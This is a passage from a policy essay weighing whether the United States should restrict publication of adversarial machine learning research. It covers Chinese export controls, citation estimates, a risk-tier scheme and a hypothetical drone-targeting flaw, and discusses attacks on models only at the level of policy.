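If the United States stopped publishing attack research, China could do the same. It is already tightening control over its AI companies. New rules in June 2026 restricted outbound investment and expanded export controls, and by early July the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting exports of AI models, according to FDD. Officials were also investigating Manus, an AI start-up connected to Meta, over its attempt to leave China.

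The export limits proposed on 16 October go further. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Beijing therefore wants to withhold some of the knowledge most useful for attacks.

But the draft does not cover technology already public through academic papers or open-source releases. Companies that want to release AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, and foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and public comments closed on 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes a state-affiliated account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing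 by 22 October.

China has not restricted ordinary attack papers so far. It is unclear whether the exemption for published work allows a researcher to publish a new result on a restricted technology. Officials could also tighten the registration system later, and an American ban would give them a reason to do so.

If both countries stopped publishing on adversarial machine learning, American readers would lose more papers than Chinese readers would, because China publishes about 50% more. Americans would also lose access to some of the best recent work, including several of the strongest suffix attacks.

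### Does China gain more than it gives?

Supporters of restriction can reply that the exchange is already unequal, because China reads everything the United States publishes and gives less back. Citations offer a rough test of this claim, and American papers do get a larger share of their citations from abroad than Chinese papers do. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) reports that about 57% of citations to Chinese papers come from within China, while about 37% of citations to American papers come from within the United States.

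The size of China's scientific output explains much of the difference. Chinese-linked papers make up almost 30% of the world's total, nearly twice the American share, so one would expect more citations from China to papers of every kind. Chinese papers get about 1.9 times as many citations from home as one would expect from China's share of output, while the figure for American papers is about 2.4 times, so Chinese researchers do not seem unusually inclined to cite their compatriots.

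Nobody seems to have published figures on how often the United States and China cite each other in adversarial machine learning, so the estimate below applies Wagner and Simon's percentages to the citation totals calculated from ETO's data. It assumes that other countries cite American and Chinese work in proportion to how many articles they publish in the field.

| | Citations to American articles | Citations to Chinese articles |
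|---|---|---|
| Total | 263,000 | 233,000 |
| Share from abroad | 63% | 43% |
| Number from abroad | 166,000 | 100,000 |
| Estimated number from the other country | 55,000 | 25,000 |

On this estimate, Chinese researchers cite American work about twice as often as Americans cite Chinese work, partly because Chinese researchers publish more articles. Each Chinese article cites American work about six times on average, compared with about four citations to Chinese work per American article. Using CSET's older figure of 35% for the foreign share of Chinese citations would reduce the 25,000 to about 20,000. The percentages in the table come from science in general, so the true numbers could be quite different.

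The reply is therefore partly right, since China probably draws more on American papers than the United States draws on Chinese ones. But a ban would not take away the papers Chinese researchers already have, and they could reproduce many of the new general methods. The United States also benefits from publishing openly, even if China shares nothing in return, because outsiders everywhere test American defences, so the exchange can be worth keeping even if it is unequal.

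### A general attack and a flaw in a targeting system

Wagner and Simon propose "smart openness", which would sort research by risk before deciding who may collaborate on it. Experts would consider what harm a field could cause, how likely it is and how severe it would be. A field is green, and fully open, if all three risks are low. It is yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or the consequences could be catastrophic. Yellow work would need extra scrutiny, or registration and partners from allied countries. Red work would be classified or limited to Americans.

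The scheme puts AI in the red tier until experts can divide it up. Wagner and Simon suggest that some theoretical machine learning could be green, computer vision would be yellow and autonomous targeting would stay red. They also want Americans to work with other countries in fields where those countries lead. That is hard to reconcile with an allies-only rule for a subject like image attacks, where China publishes the most.

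Suppose an American university team finds a new way to alter pictures so that most image classifiers mislabel them, and military testers find that the targeting software on one American drone often mistakes a particular vehicle for a civilian lorry. Both problems would take 18 months to fix. For illustration, assume that other groups would discover the university team's attack at an average rate of twice a year, and that China would discover the drone's flaw at an average rate of once every 20 years.

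| | General image attack | Flaw in the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Who could find it | Anyone with an open-weight model | Mainly people with access to the drone |
| Average time until rediscovery | 6 months | 20 years |
| Chance of staying secret until the repair | 5% | 93% |
| Who needs to know | Makers of cars, cameras, medical scanners and many other products | The contractor, the drone's operators and allies who use it |
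| Likely tier under smart openness | Yellow | Red |

Withholding the general attack would almost certainly not keep anyone safe until the repair was ready, and meanwhile carmakers and hospitals wouldn't know to test their systems against it. The university team might privately warn a few large companies and publish some weeks later, to give those companies time to prepare without keeping everyone else uninformed for long.

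The drone's flaw is worth keeping secret, because publication would help an enemy and the few people who can fix it already know about it. The main danger of secrecy is that staff on another programme that uses the same software may not be allowed to read the report, and so may never learn that their system has the same fault.

The 93% figure also depends on good security and an unusual design. If spies could be expected to steal the report once every ten years on average, the chance of keeping the secret until the repair would fall to 80%. If the contractor had built the software on a public image model, Chinese researchers could look for the flaw in that model. At a discovery rate of one a year, the chance of keeping the secret would be only 22%.

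If the university's attack also works on the drone, the military could classify its own test result and still let the team publish the method. A Chinese reader might guess that the attack would fool the drone but could not easily check. Without the paper, the military's own testers might never have thought to try the attack.
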